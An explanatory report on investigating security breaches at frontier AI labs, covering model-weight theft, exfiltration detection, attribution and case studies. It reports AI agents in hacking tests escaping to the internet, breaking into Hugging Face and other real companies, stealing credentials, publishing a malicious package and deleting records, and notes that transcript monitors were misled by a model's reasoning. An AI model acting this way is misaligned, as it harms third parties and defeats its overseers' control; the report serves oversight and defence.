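# Who should investigate security breaches at frontier AI labs, and under what arrangements

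## What a breach at an AI lab is, and what an investigation must find out

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A security breach occurs when a person or program gets into the lab's systems or data without permission. When a company of any kind is breached, it usually detects the intrusion, shuts out the intruder and restores its systems (incident response), and someone reconstructs what happened from logs and other digital traces. It is much less clear who should do that reconstruction at an AI lab. The lab holds nearly all the evidence, while the possible harm reaches well beyond its customers. Since 2026, there has also been the possibility that the intruder is one of the lab's own models.

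### Model weights

The most valuable thing a thief can take from a lab is the file containing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US research organisation RAND, concentrates on the weights because they condense the computing power, data and research that went into the model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a thief with the weights would pay only to run the model. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout of the network before training, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

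A leak of customer data also does lasting harm, and the copies can't be recalled, but the company can make some of the stolen data worthless by cancelling passwords, access tokens and card numbers. It can't cancel stolen model weights, which work for as long as the holder has the hardware to run them. The holder doesn't get many of the lab's safeguards, because the filters that screen requests, the standing instructions to the model and the monitoring for abuse are separate software on the lab's servers. The holder can also remove, by further training, safeguards that the lab trained into the model, such as refusing dangerous requests. In tests that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise more than a hundredfold, but someone running a stolen copy has no reason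 to add them.

Few thefts of model weights have been publicly confirmed. Nevo and colleagues knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; they cite press reports about models from Meta (2023) and the French company Mistral (2024). Reports of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model without needing a copy of the weights, are much more numerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of it many times, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The number of attempts to steal weights is not public. In 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt.

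Stolen weights are easier to trace than stolen know-how because they are a definite file, often terabytes in size, and a transfer that large is comparatively easy to notice. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that training methods and design ideas are held in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation is enough to pass some of them on.

### Four kinds of breach

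Breaches differ by who or what goes where it should not.

- An outside intruder has no legitimate access and breaks in. In 2024 intruders reached users' authentication secrets at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and is not itself a frontier lab, as Gülen (2024), in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, reported.
- An insider misuses access that the lab granted for work, which is what US prosecutors in 2024 accused a Google engineer of doing.
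- An intruder comes in through a supplier or partner. In March 2026 thieves stole a key to an unnamed developer's models from METR, a research organisation that tests such models.
- The lab's own AI agents exceed their limits. An agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one; in July 2026 agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face.

The METR theft had modest consequences. The stolen key gave access to publicly available models, and the thieves used about $600,000 of free credits in three weeks, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). METR's heavy normal usage hid the theft and the key had no spending limit, so anyone reconstructing the breach would need records from METR as well as from the developer.

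The categories also overlap. The July break-in was both an outside attack on Hugging Face and a failure by OpenAI to contain its own agents. This matters when choosing an investigator, because a lab that is the source of an attack has more to lose from the findings than a lab that is only the victim. Alper reports that Anthropic's agents also broke into outside systems, and that Meta and Google say they have seen similar behaviour from theirs.

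### How well the labs can keep intruders out

Nevo and colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts, grade a lab's defences in five security levels, according to the attacker a system should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, meaning one person with limited skill, several days and up to $1,000. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals with several weeks and up to $10,000. Level 3 covers insiders and criminal syndicates, the latter represented by ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million. Levels 4 and 5 cover states, and a system at level 5 would withstand even the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. In 2024 they judged that level 5 protection was not yet feasible for a model connected to the internet, and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years. A first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now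 sets out requirements for level 5.

RAND says the levels are guidance, not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a statement that a lab "is at level 3" is someone's judgement.

The Financial Times has reported such a judgement, that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3. According to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah, the newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, writes that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times on the record that neither fully reaches level 3. Anthropic had conceded in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said it believed no leading developer had reached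 the required level. Gupta mentions no such admission by OpenAI, so the claim about Anthropic seems better supported. If the Financial Times is right, a capable state could probably get in, but its report offers no evidence that one has.

The levels also matter for investigations because they include record-keeping. RAND's level 1 benchmark includes an access log, and level 2 adds a log of all sensitive interactions and monitoring of every copy of the weights across the network. A lab that never kept these records cannot create them after a breach. Even with good logs, a finding of "no evidence of theft" deserves less trust when the suspect is a state. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years.

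### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents being tested compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test answers. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The date of Hugging Face's full account follows from Fortune (2026) and the updates that OpenAI (2026) added to its first public statement.

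| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices that models under test have reached the internet |
| 8 July | Agents in a later series of tests get out to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
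| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges its part |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a 23-page reconstruction |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the summary of the findings in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI stated that the incident had no impact on its own customers' data. *What Also Happened*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a statement OpenAI made after the August report, saying it had notified dozens of third parties in a wider review of its models' activity.

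### Five questions

An investigation has to establish whether the breach is still going on, what was taken, how it happened, who did it and who is responsible. All five questions arose in the July incident, and some were answered much sooner than others.

Whether an intrusion is still going on determines what security staff do in the next hour. By 16 July Hugging Face had removed the agents from its systems and was rebuilding trust in those systems. But OpenAI, which had not yet connected that breach with its own tests, found agents still active in its research systems three days later.

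The inventory of what was taken usually starts out rough and becomes more precise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) listed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but the company was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. After reconstructing the intrusion, it found that the only customer content accessed was the solutions to the hacking test, in five datasets, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring*. The inventory matters much more than usual after a suspected theft of weights, because a lab that could not rule out the theft of a complete copy would have to plan for a permanent loss.

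To explain how a breach happened, investigators look for the root cause, the technical or organisational failure without which it would not have happened. Hugging Face found and closed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in. But an investigation of its systems alone could not have established why a test at OpenAI had reached Hugging Face at all, because OpenAI held the records that could explain it.

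Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an intrusion, came in stages. On 16 July Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but did not know which model powered the agents. The link to OpenAI emerged on 20 July, when the two companies compared their findings.

Identifying the agents that carried out the attack did not settle who was responsible for it. In The Korea Times, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to talk of an AI acting on its own, since people had decided to switch the safeguards off. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, stressed that the models had carried out the hack by themselves as far as anyone could tell. These views are largely compatible, because Shea-Blymyer is describing how the attack ran while Cools is asking who made it possible. Even if the models were highly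 autonomous, that does not excuse the company that ran the test. The strongest evidence for Cools's view came later, from OpenAI itself. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports the company's admission that it had known since late May of models under test reaching the internet, and that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. A technical reconstruction can supply the facts, but a court or regulator must decide whether they amount to negligence in law.

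### Who wants which answer first

The parties to a breach want these answers in different orders. The lab first needs to know whether the intruder is still inside. Its insurer will ask early how the intruder got in and who it was, because a policy may require certain precautions or exclude attacks by states. Affected third parties want to know what the intruder took from them. OpenAI was in that position on 17 July, when it approached Hugging Face as a worried customer, three days before it learned that its own agents were the likely intruders.

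Police want to know who committed the breach, and they need evidence that a court will accept. Hugging Face reported the July breach to law enforcement, though Combs (2026) could not get a comment from the FBI for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. The public mostly wants to know who is responsible and whether it could happen again, and it can learn this only if somebody publishes the findings. According to Fortune, security researchers and executives put considerable pressure on OpenAI to tell its side of the story.

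These wishes conflict. Wiping and rebuilding a compromised machine is a quick way to remove an intruder, but unless someone copies the machine first, it destroys evidence that police or an outside investigator may need. A prompt public statement helps other possible victims check their systems, but it can also alert a human intruder who does not yet know that the breach has been discovered. An investigator who works for one party will tend to start with that party's question and may have no mandate to pursue the others.

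There are five candidates for the work:

- The lab's own security team knows the systems and can start within minutes, but it has to judge its own employer and sometimes itself.
- A forensic firm is a private company that the lab or its lawyers hire to reconstruct a breach from logs, disk images and other traces.
- Independent reviewers are outside research bodies that examine an incident on terms agreed with the lab and without payment from it.
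- Police, intelligence agencies and regulators act under public law, and some of them can compel a lab to hand over evidence.
- A public investigation board would establish causes and recommend changes without punishing anyone, much as air accident investigators do.

Several investigators can work on one case. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI had its own staff and the security company CrowdStrike investigating. The research groups METR and Redwood Research were assessing how the models had behaved, and a committee of OpenAI's board was overseeing the review. Hugging Face had separately brought in forensic specialists.

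## Investigation by the lab's own security team

The lab's own staff nearly always begin the investigation, even when someone else ends up leading it. They control the affected machines, and their actions in the first few hours largely determine how much evidence later investigators will have.

### From the alert to the report

An investigation starts with an alert. Monitoring software may flag a login from an unusual place, or a customer, a journalist or another company may call to report a problem. Security teams at large companies get far more alerts than they can look into and rightly dismiss most of them. The usual failure at this stage is therefore that somebody sees a real signal and doesn't pass it on. In late May 2026, for example, a team noticed unauthorised communication by OpenAI's models, but nobody escalated it, as Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, recalled in a letter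 to Anthropic.

The team next contains the breach by disconnecting machines, cancelling passwords and keys, and blocking the addresses the intruder is using. If they do this one machine at a time, the intruder may notice and move elsewhere, so teams often prefer to find all the intruder's points of access and close them together, unless data is leaving at that moment. Teams most easily destroy evidence during containment. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may hold the only copy of the intruder's program. A virtual machine in the cloud may exist only for the few minutes a job takes, and any evidence on it disappears with it unless the lab has arranged to store that evidence elsewhere.

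The team therefore has to preserve evidence before it cleans up. It takes disk images, which are complete copies of a drive that include deleted files not yet overwritten, and suspends the automatic deletion of old logs. The team may discover that the lab never recorded the relevant events, or deleted the records after 30 days. An intruder with administrator rights, meaning the power to change anything on a machine, can also erase log entries, switch logging off or write false entries. The standard protection is to send every entry immediately to a separate system that the machine's administrators can't alter. An intruder can then stop new entries but can't remove the old ones. If the intruder also controlled the separate system, its contents prove very little.

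Someone should keep a chain of custody, which is a record of who held each item of evidence and when. The team also computes a hash of each disk image. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the image changes. Engineers trying to restore a service tend to skip these steps. For example, an engineer might copy a log file to a laptop, open it and save it without writing that down. This doesn't affect the repair, but a defence lawyer can later argue that the file is unreliable.

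The team builds a timeline from the preserved records. Machines' clocks disagree, sometimes by minutes, and logs use different time zones, so an effect can seem to come before its cause. The intruder may also have entered before the earliest recorded trace, through a machine that kept no logs.

The team works out the scope of a breach by listing everything that each stolen password or key could have opened and checking those systems one by one. It may check only the systems with good logs and assume the rest are untouched.

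To find the root cause, the team has to keep investigating after it finds the first plausible failure. A stolen password may explain how someone got in, but not why a password alone was enough or why nobody noticed for weeks. The answers often involve budgets and management decisions, which the lab's own employees may be reluctant to investigate.

Finally, the team writes a report for its managers. A good report states how confident the team is in each finding and lists what it couldn't establish. Legal deadlines may force the lab to give a first account before the investigation is finished, and first accounts can be wrong, as was Microsoft's of how intruders had obtained one of its signing keys.

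### Testing whether the weights left

After a serious intrusion at a frontier lab, the lab's security team has to find out whether anyone copied the weights. It starts by listing every place where a copy exists, including backups, intermediate versions saved during training, and the servers that handle customer requests, some of which may belong to a cloud provider. It then checks which accounts could read those copies and which did. A large model is stored as many separate files, and it is a strong warning sign if an account read all of them in sequence without running a job that needed them. The team also looks for signs that someone was preparing to move the weights out, such as large archives or encrypted files on machines that normally hold neither.

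The team next checks outbound traffic. Network equipment can record how many bytes each machine sent, where and when, without recording the content. The team adds up all the traffic it can't explain and compares the total with the size of the model. If the machines that could read a 1-terabyte model sent only 40 gigabytes to unexplained destinations, a complete copy did not leave over that network. The comparison should use the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing, because a thief can first halve the file's size by converting the weights to a coarser number format, which reduces quality somewhat.

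The time it takes to steal a model depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB. At 1 gigabit per second, which is 125 million bytes per second, the transfer takes 10¹² ÷ 125,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Transfer rate | Time to copy 1 TB | Amount copied in a day |
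|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) | 2.2 hours | 10.8 TB |
| 100 Mbit/s (12.5 MB/s) | 22 hours | 1.08 TB |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 86 GB |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 8.6 GB |

At two bytes per parameter, also a common format, all the times double.

A fast theft produces a large spike in traffic, but the lab has only about two hours to respond. An alert that waits in a queue overnight comes too late, so an automatic system has to cut the connection. A slow theft leaves days or weeks for a response but is much harder to see. If a group of servers normally sends 50 MB/s to customers, a thief who takes 1 MB/s adds 2%, which is easily lost in the daily variation. To catch that, the lab has to add up traffic by destination over weeks and keep the records for longer than the theft lasts. After OpenAI's agents escaped to the internet in July 2026, the company took eleven days to detect suspicious activity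 in its research systems. At 1 MB/s, a thief could have copied about 950 GB in that time.

A lab can make the slow method harder by blocking all outbound connections except those on an approved list. Any attempt to reach another address then stands out, however little data it carries, though an intruder could still try to send data through an approved channel. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists this among the measures the company took in a security drive that began in April 2026. The company says it also cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, which leaves investigators fewer accounts to check.

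Network records also miss some thefts. Someone could carry out a terabyte of data on a pocket-sized drive. Data copied from the lab's cloud account to another account at the same provider may never pass through the lab's network, so the team also needs the provider's logs. Searching for the model online can confirm a theft if a copy turns up, but a state that stole the weights for its own use would have no reason to publish them.

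A finding of "no evidence that the weights left" is therefore only as reliable as the search behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that the team puts the chance of a theft at 10% before looking at the logs. If a search of the logs would detect 95% of thefts and it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6% (0.10 × 0.05, divided by 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90). If the search would detect only 20% of thefts, the chance falls to about 8%. With no logs, it stays at 10%. A lab that reports finding no evidence should therefore also disclose which records it had and what period they covered. If logs that should exist are missing, suspicion should rise, because an intruder might have deleted them.

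### OpenAI's intrusion of 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest technology. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the New York Times. According to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, which relays the Times report, OpenAI also informed its board, and the hacker did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its AI.

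Two people with knowledge of the matter told the Times that executives decided not to disclose the hack publicly because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. OpenAI did not report the hack to the police or the FBI. According to Business Insider, OpenAI said it had "identified and fixed" the underlying security issue. Fortune (2024) reports that the hacker was not thought to be connected to a foreign government.

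The executives' reasoning is understandable if the purpose of disclosure is to protect customers, but it overlooks the information the hacker took about the design of OpenAI's technology. The judgement that no foreign government was involved also deserves some caution. OpenAI may well have been right, but it had an interest in the answer as well as the evidence, and it didn't ask the FBI, which might have been able to compare the hacker's traces with other cases. At least one employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was worried enough about the breach to write to the board.

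### Claude Mythos Preview and the supplier's environment

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too capable at hacking for general release. On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen.

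One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Fortune (2026). The group guessed where Claude Mythos was located from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The hackers had broken into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The group reportedly gave Mythos only harmless tasks, such as creating websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

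Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through a supplier's environment. It said it had so far detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic does not seem to have published a final conclusion. It is unclear how many people used the model, when they lost access, and whether the company confirmed the contractor's role.

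The group could use the model, but no report suggests it had a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the account or the supplier's connection. The case was still awkward for an internal team, because someone who enters through a supplier with working credentials and asks the model to build a website looks much like a legitimate user. Anthropic would probably need the supplier's login records to count the users, and it would need Mercor's to check the link to the earlier breach. A lab's security team has a right to these records only if the contracts provide one. The "not detected" statement of 22 April came one day after the Bloomberg report, so it can't have rested on a long search.

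### Anthropic's audit of July 2026

The best-documented internal investigation at a frontier lab is Anthropic's. After OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic decided to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates. The company began reading transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did, on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and the victims it could reach. It published its findings on 30 July.

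The review covered 141,006 test runs. In each of the three incidents, a Claude model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
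- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

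The earliest of these incidents was in April. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, and Anthropic hadn't either. According to its post of 31 August, this was because it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews of only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Once the review began, the search was very fast, but it was incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to decide where to look, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling files for METR, which Anthropic had asked for an independent review. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million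 transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). The post of 31 August had mentioned only the first three incidents.

After the fourth discovery, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then read those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. This is much stronger evidence than the July search provided, but a model reviewing transcripts can be misled by the reasoning it reads, a problem that investigators of human intruders don't usually face. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitoring tools on the incidents, the ones that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's argument that everything was a simulation also misled them.

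The September assessment also described more harm than the July post, which said that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and reached a database. According to the assessment, the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as their developers intend, mainly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that reading and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's explanation now includes biased reasoning and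 recklessness in the models as well as the open connection. It searched the training data for a single root cause of the biased reasoning but did not find one.

Anthropic's published accounts don't identify the people who made these decisions. Casar asked for the company's rules on escalating incidents to its leadership, and complained on 2 September that it had not fully answered. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. The logs matter because a transcript shows what the model did and what came back, but not necessarily everything its programs sent out afterwards. Anthropic had declined to release the logs to Congress, and Casar argued that outsiders could not test its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the attacks. On 9 September the company did publish the Mythos 5 transcript, which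 others can check.

### Speed and self-judgement

The July audit provides evidence both for and against using internal teams. In their favour, Anthropic found three incidents within about a day of starting. An outside firm would first have needed a contract, access rights and time to learn how the tests worked. Anthropic had signed the agreement for METR's investigation by 9 September, nearly seven weeks after the review began, and the work was to take at least eight more weeks. Insiders also know what normal activity looks like in their systems. A lab that investigates by itself also shows its weights and internal designs to fewer people.

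A more recent case suggests that internal monitoring can work. In early October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal data and messaging systems through flaws in other suppliers' business software. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post article, Anthropic says that its monitoring noticed the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were, and Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Each company has a commercial interest in its own version, and only the records could settle the dispute.

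One argument against relying on internal teams is that they miss some intrusions. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had initially detected its models' break-ins itself, and called this negligence. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, pointed out in the same article that Anthropic found the hacks because it started looking. The security team that investigates a missed intrusion is often the team that missed it, so it has to report its own failure.

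The lab's managers also have a stake in the result. Anthropic's first explanation was the one that reflected better on its product, and the July post contrasted the incidents with OpenAI's in Anthropic's favour. This need not have been dishonest. Anthropic attributes the overstatement to a hurried preliminary analysis, and an outside team with one week might have made the same mistake. Anthropic also deserves credit for correcting it in public. Still, a company is likely to examine a flattering explanation less strictly than an unflattering one, and preparing files for an outsider exposed the gap in Anthropic's search, which OpenAI's disclosure had prompted.

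Anthropic has also tried using a model as an internal critic. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether a draft risk report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes, noted its conflict of interest and called the section largely faithful. It also judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had blacked out an entire incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published the criticisms. This is a useful check on a report's wording, but Anthropic trained the reviewer, selected it and chose the question.

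### Internal audit

A lab could keep the advantages of insiders while making them less dependent on management by setting up an internal audit function, a group of employees who check the company's controls and report directly to the board. Banks and listed companies routinely have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how one could work at an AI lab. They found little evidence that existing outside checks on labs cover the whole organisation. Most assess a particular model's capabilities or certify particular security practices.

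The proposed audit areas most relevant here are logging, access controls, incident response and the protection of weights. Before a breach, an auditor could check whether the logs exist, how long the lab keeps them and whether an administrator could delete them. This may be the auditor's most valuable contribution, because the lab can still close the gaps. After a breach, the auditor could review the security team's work and ask what the team had not searched.

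The lab can employ the auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or appoint its own chief auditor who brings in specialists. Outsiders are less dependent on management, but every additional person with access to sensitive technical information adds a security risk. Gomez and colleagues see an advantage in the mixed arrangement because the chief auditor can have full access and give each specialist only the information the task requires. This seems the most sensible of the three for investigating breaches. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires its signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them choose who does the assessing.

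OpenAI's board knew about the intrusion in 2023, so it did not need an internal auditor reporting directly to it to find out. An auditor could have challenged the reasons for staying silent, but the board could still have accepted them. In the Mythos case, an auditor might have asked beforehand how suppliers control their contractors' accounts.

The July 2026 incidents look like the most promising case for an audit, because an audit of monitoring would have shown that Anthropic reviewed most test transcripts only by sampling. But auditors plan their work around the company's own view of its risks. Anthropic's April 2026 security drive had overlooked tests, especially those run by suppliers, so an audit based on the same view might have overlooked them too. Gomez and colleagues also cite earlier work on how hard it is to preserve independence in fast-moving companies led by their founders.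 Even a fully independent auditor reports to a board whose members answer for the company, and the board can keep the report private.

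## How investigators decide who did it, and how others can check

A security team can often explain how an intruder got in long before it can name the intruder. Logs record what machines did, and investigators have to infer from them who was operating the machines and who, if anyone, gave the orders. Because nearly every clue has other possible explanations, their conclusion is a judgement, and outsiders need some way to assess how strong it is.

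### From traces to a name

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the evidence into three layers. The technical layer covers how the intrusion worked, the operational layer covers what kind of operation it was, including its targets, habits and required preparation, and the strategic layer covers who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one layer to the next, because a log can show which program opened a connection but not what the program's owner wanted.

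Investigators usually begin with indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an intruder, such as network addresses, file hashes and characteristic sequences of actions. A single address proves little, since attackers route their traffic through hijacked or rented machines in other countries. It becomes more useful when it turns up in several intrusions, because attackers reuse servers and code to save effort. Working hours and language can also help, although both are easy to fake. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in 2014, they noted that the officers' systems checked for instructions only during business hours in Shanghai and stopped at lunchtime. The Russian security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto and suspected native speakers.

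On the operational layer, investigators ask what the attacker must have known beforehand. The makers of Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, needed details of those particular machines and probably a set of them to practise on. Few governments could have obtained these. At an AI lab, an intruder who goes straight to the servers that hold the weights has probably had help from an insider or spent a long time on reconnaissance. Rid and Buchanan advise considering an insider more likely whenever an attack required internal knowledge that is hard to get.

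Motive narrows the list of suspects less in a breach at an AI lab than it did in the centrifuge case, because rival companies, criminals and many governments could all use a frontier model. Even with a good suspect, investigators still have to work out who sponsored the breach. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, points out that the kind of attribution someone needs depends on the decision they face. A network administrator needs to know which machines to block, a prosecutor needs a person, and a government considering sanctions needs the party ultimately responsible. Naming that party also raises legal and political questions, such as whether a state is responsible for hackers it tolerates but doesn't direct.

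Investigators can link the machines to an organisation through an individual. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley of the security company CrowdStrike used website registrations to trace the online name "cpyy" to a man who had posted photographs online. Some showed his office, and Hartley matched the building to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, but the rival firms FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of such research in general.

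### The Diamond Model

Many analysts organise these clues using the model in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013). Recorded Future's *Applying Threat Intelligence to the Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* describes the basic unit as a single event with four features: the adversary, the infrastructure (such as servers and addresses), the capability (such as malicious programs) and the victim. Analysts draw these as the corners of a diamond and use the ones they know to find the rest.

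Suppose a lab finds an unfamiliar program on a server. The program contacts an address that a second company recognises from its own breach. Investigators find another program in the second breach, and an email account in the registration details of a third server. Analysts group events that share enough features into a cluster and give it a working name. This shows only that the same people probably carried out several intrusions. Analysts need separate evidence to say that those people work for a particular government.

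Security researchers at Cisco Talos warn that the method can go wrong when different groups carry out different stages of one attack. The people who gained access to Claude Mythos in April 2026 reportedly relied on information that other hackers had taken from Mercor. An analyst who attributed both intrusions to one adversary would have merged two groups that may never have met. Rid and Buchanan also caution that the method's mathematical notation can suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

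### Clues that share a source

Bayes' rule shows how much a set of clues should change an investigator's mind. It works with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The weight of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue would be if the suspect did it than if someone else did. If the clues are independent, the investigator multiplies:

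new odds = prior odds × ratio of clue 1 × ratio of clue 2 × ratio of clue 3

Suppose a lab's investigators begin with odds of 1:4, or a 20% probability, that a group they call X carried out a breach. They then find a program like the ones X uses (a ratio of 5), a server set up in X's usual way (4) and X's preferred method of hiding stolen files (3). Multiplying these ratios gives 60, which raises the odds to 15:1, or a probability of about 94%.

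Now suppose that all three clues come from one toolset, which includes the program, the server setup instructions and the hiding method. Anyone who has the toolset will leave all three traces, so the clues amount to one observation. If their combined ratio is only 5, the odds are 5:4 and the probability is 56%. If a rival of X might also have planted the toolset to mislead investigators, the ratio falls further, say to 1.25.

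| What the three clues are | Combined ratio | Odds that X did it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60 | 15:1 | 94% |
| Traces of one toolset | 5 | 1.25:1 | 56% |
| Traces of one toolset that a rival may have planted | 1.25 | 0.31:1 | 24% |

Shared toolsets make it harder to identify who carried out a breach. FireEye has described "digital quartermasters", suppliers that provide the same software to several affiliated groups. AI models may well make the problem worse, since two unrelated groups that ask the same model to write their programs could get similar code.

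Investigators rarely have the statistics to calculate such ratios, and Rid and Buchanan argue that no formula can produce an attribution. Thinking in these terms is still useful because it makes investigators ask whether their clues are independent, since ten similarities with a known group may amount to as little as one piece of evidence.

### False flags

A false flag is evidence that an attacker plants to incriminate someone else. In February 2018, a destructive program later named Olympic Destroyer hit the computers of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang during the opening ceremony, disrupting the Wi-Fi, the website and ticketing. Security companies soon noticed that the program resembled the tools of several groups, including Chinese groups and Lazarus, which many researchers link to North Korea.

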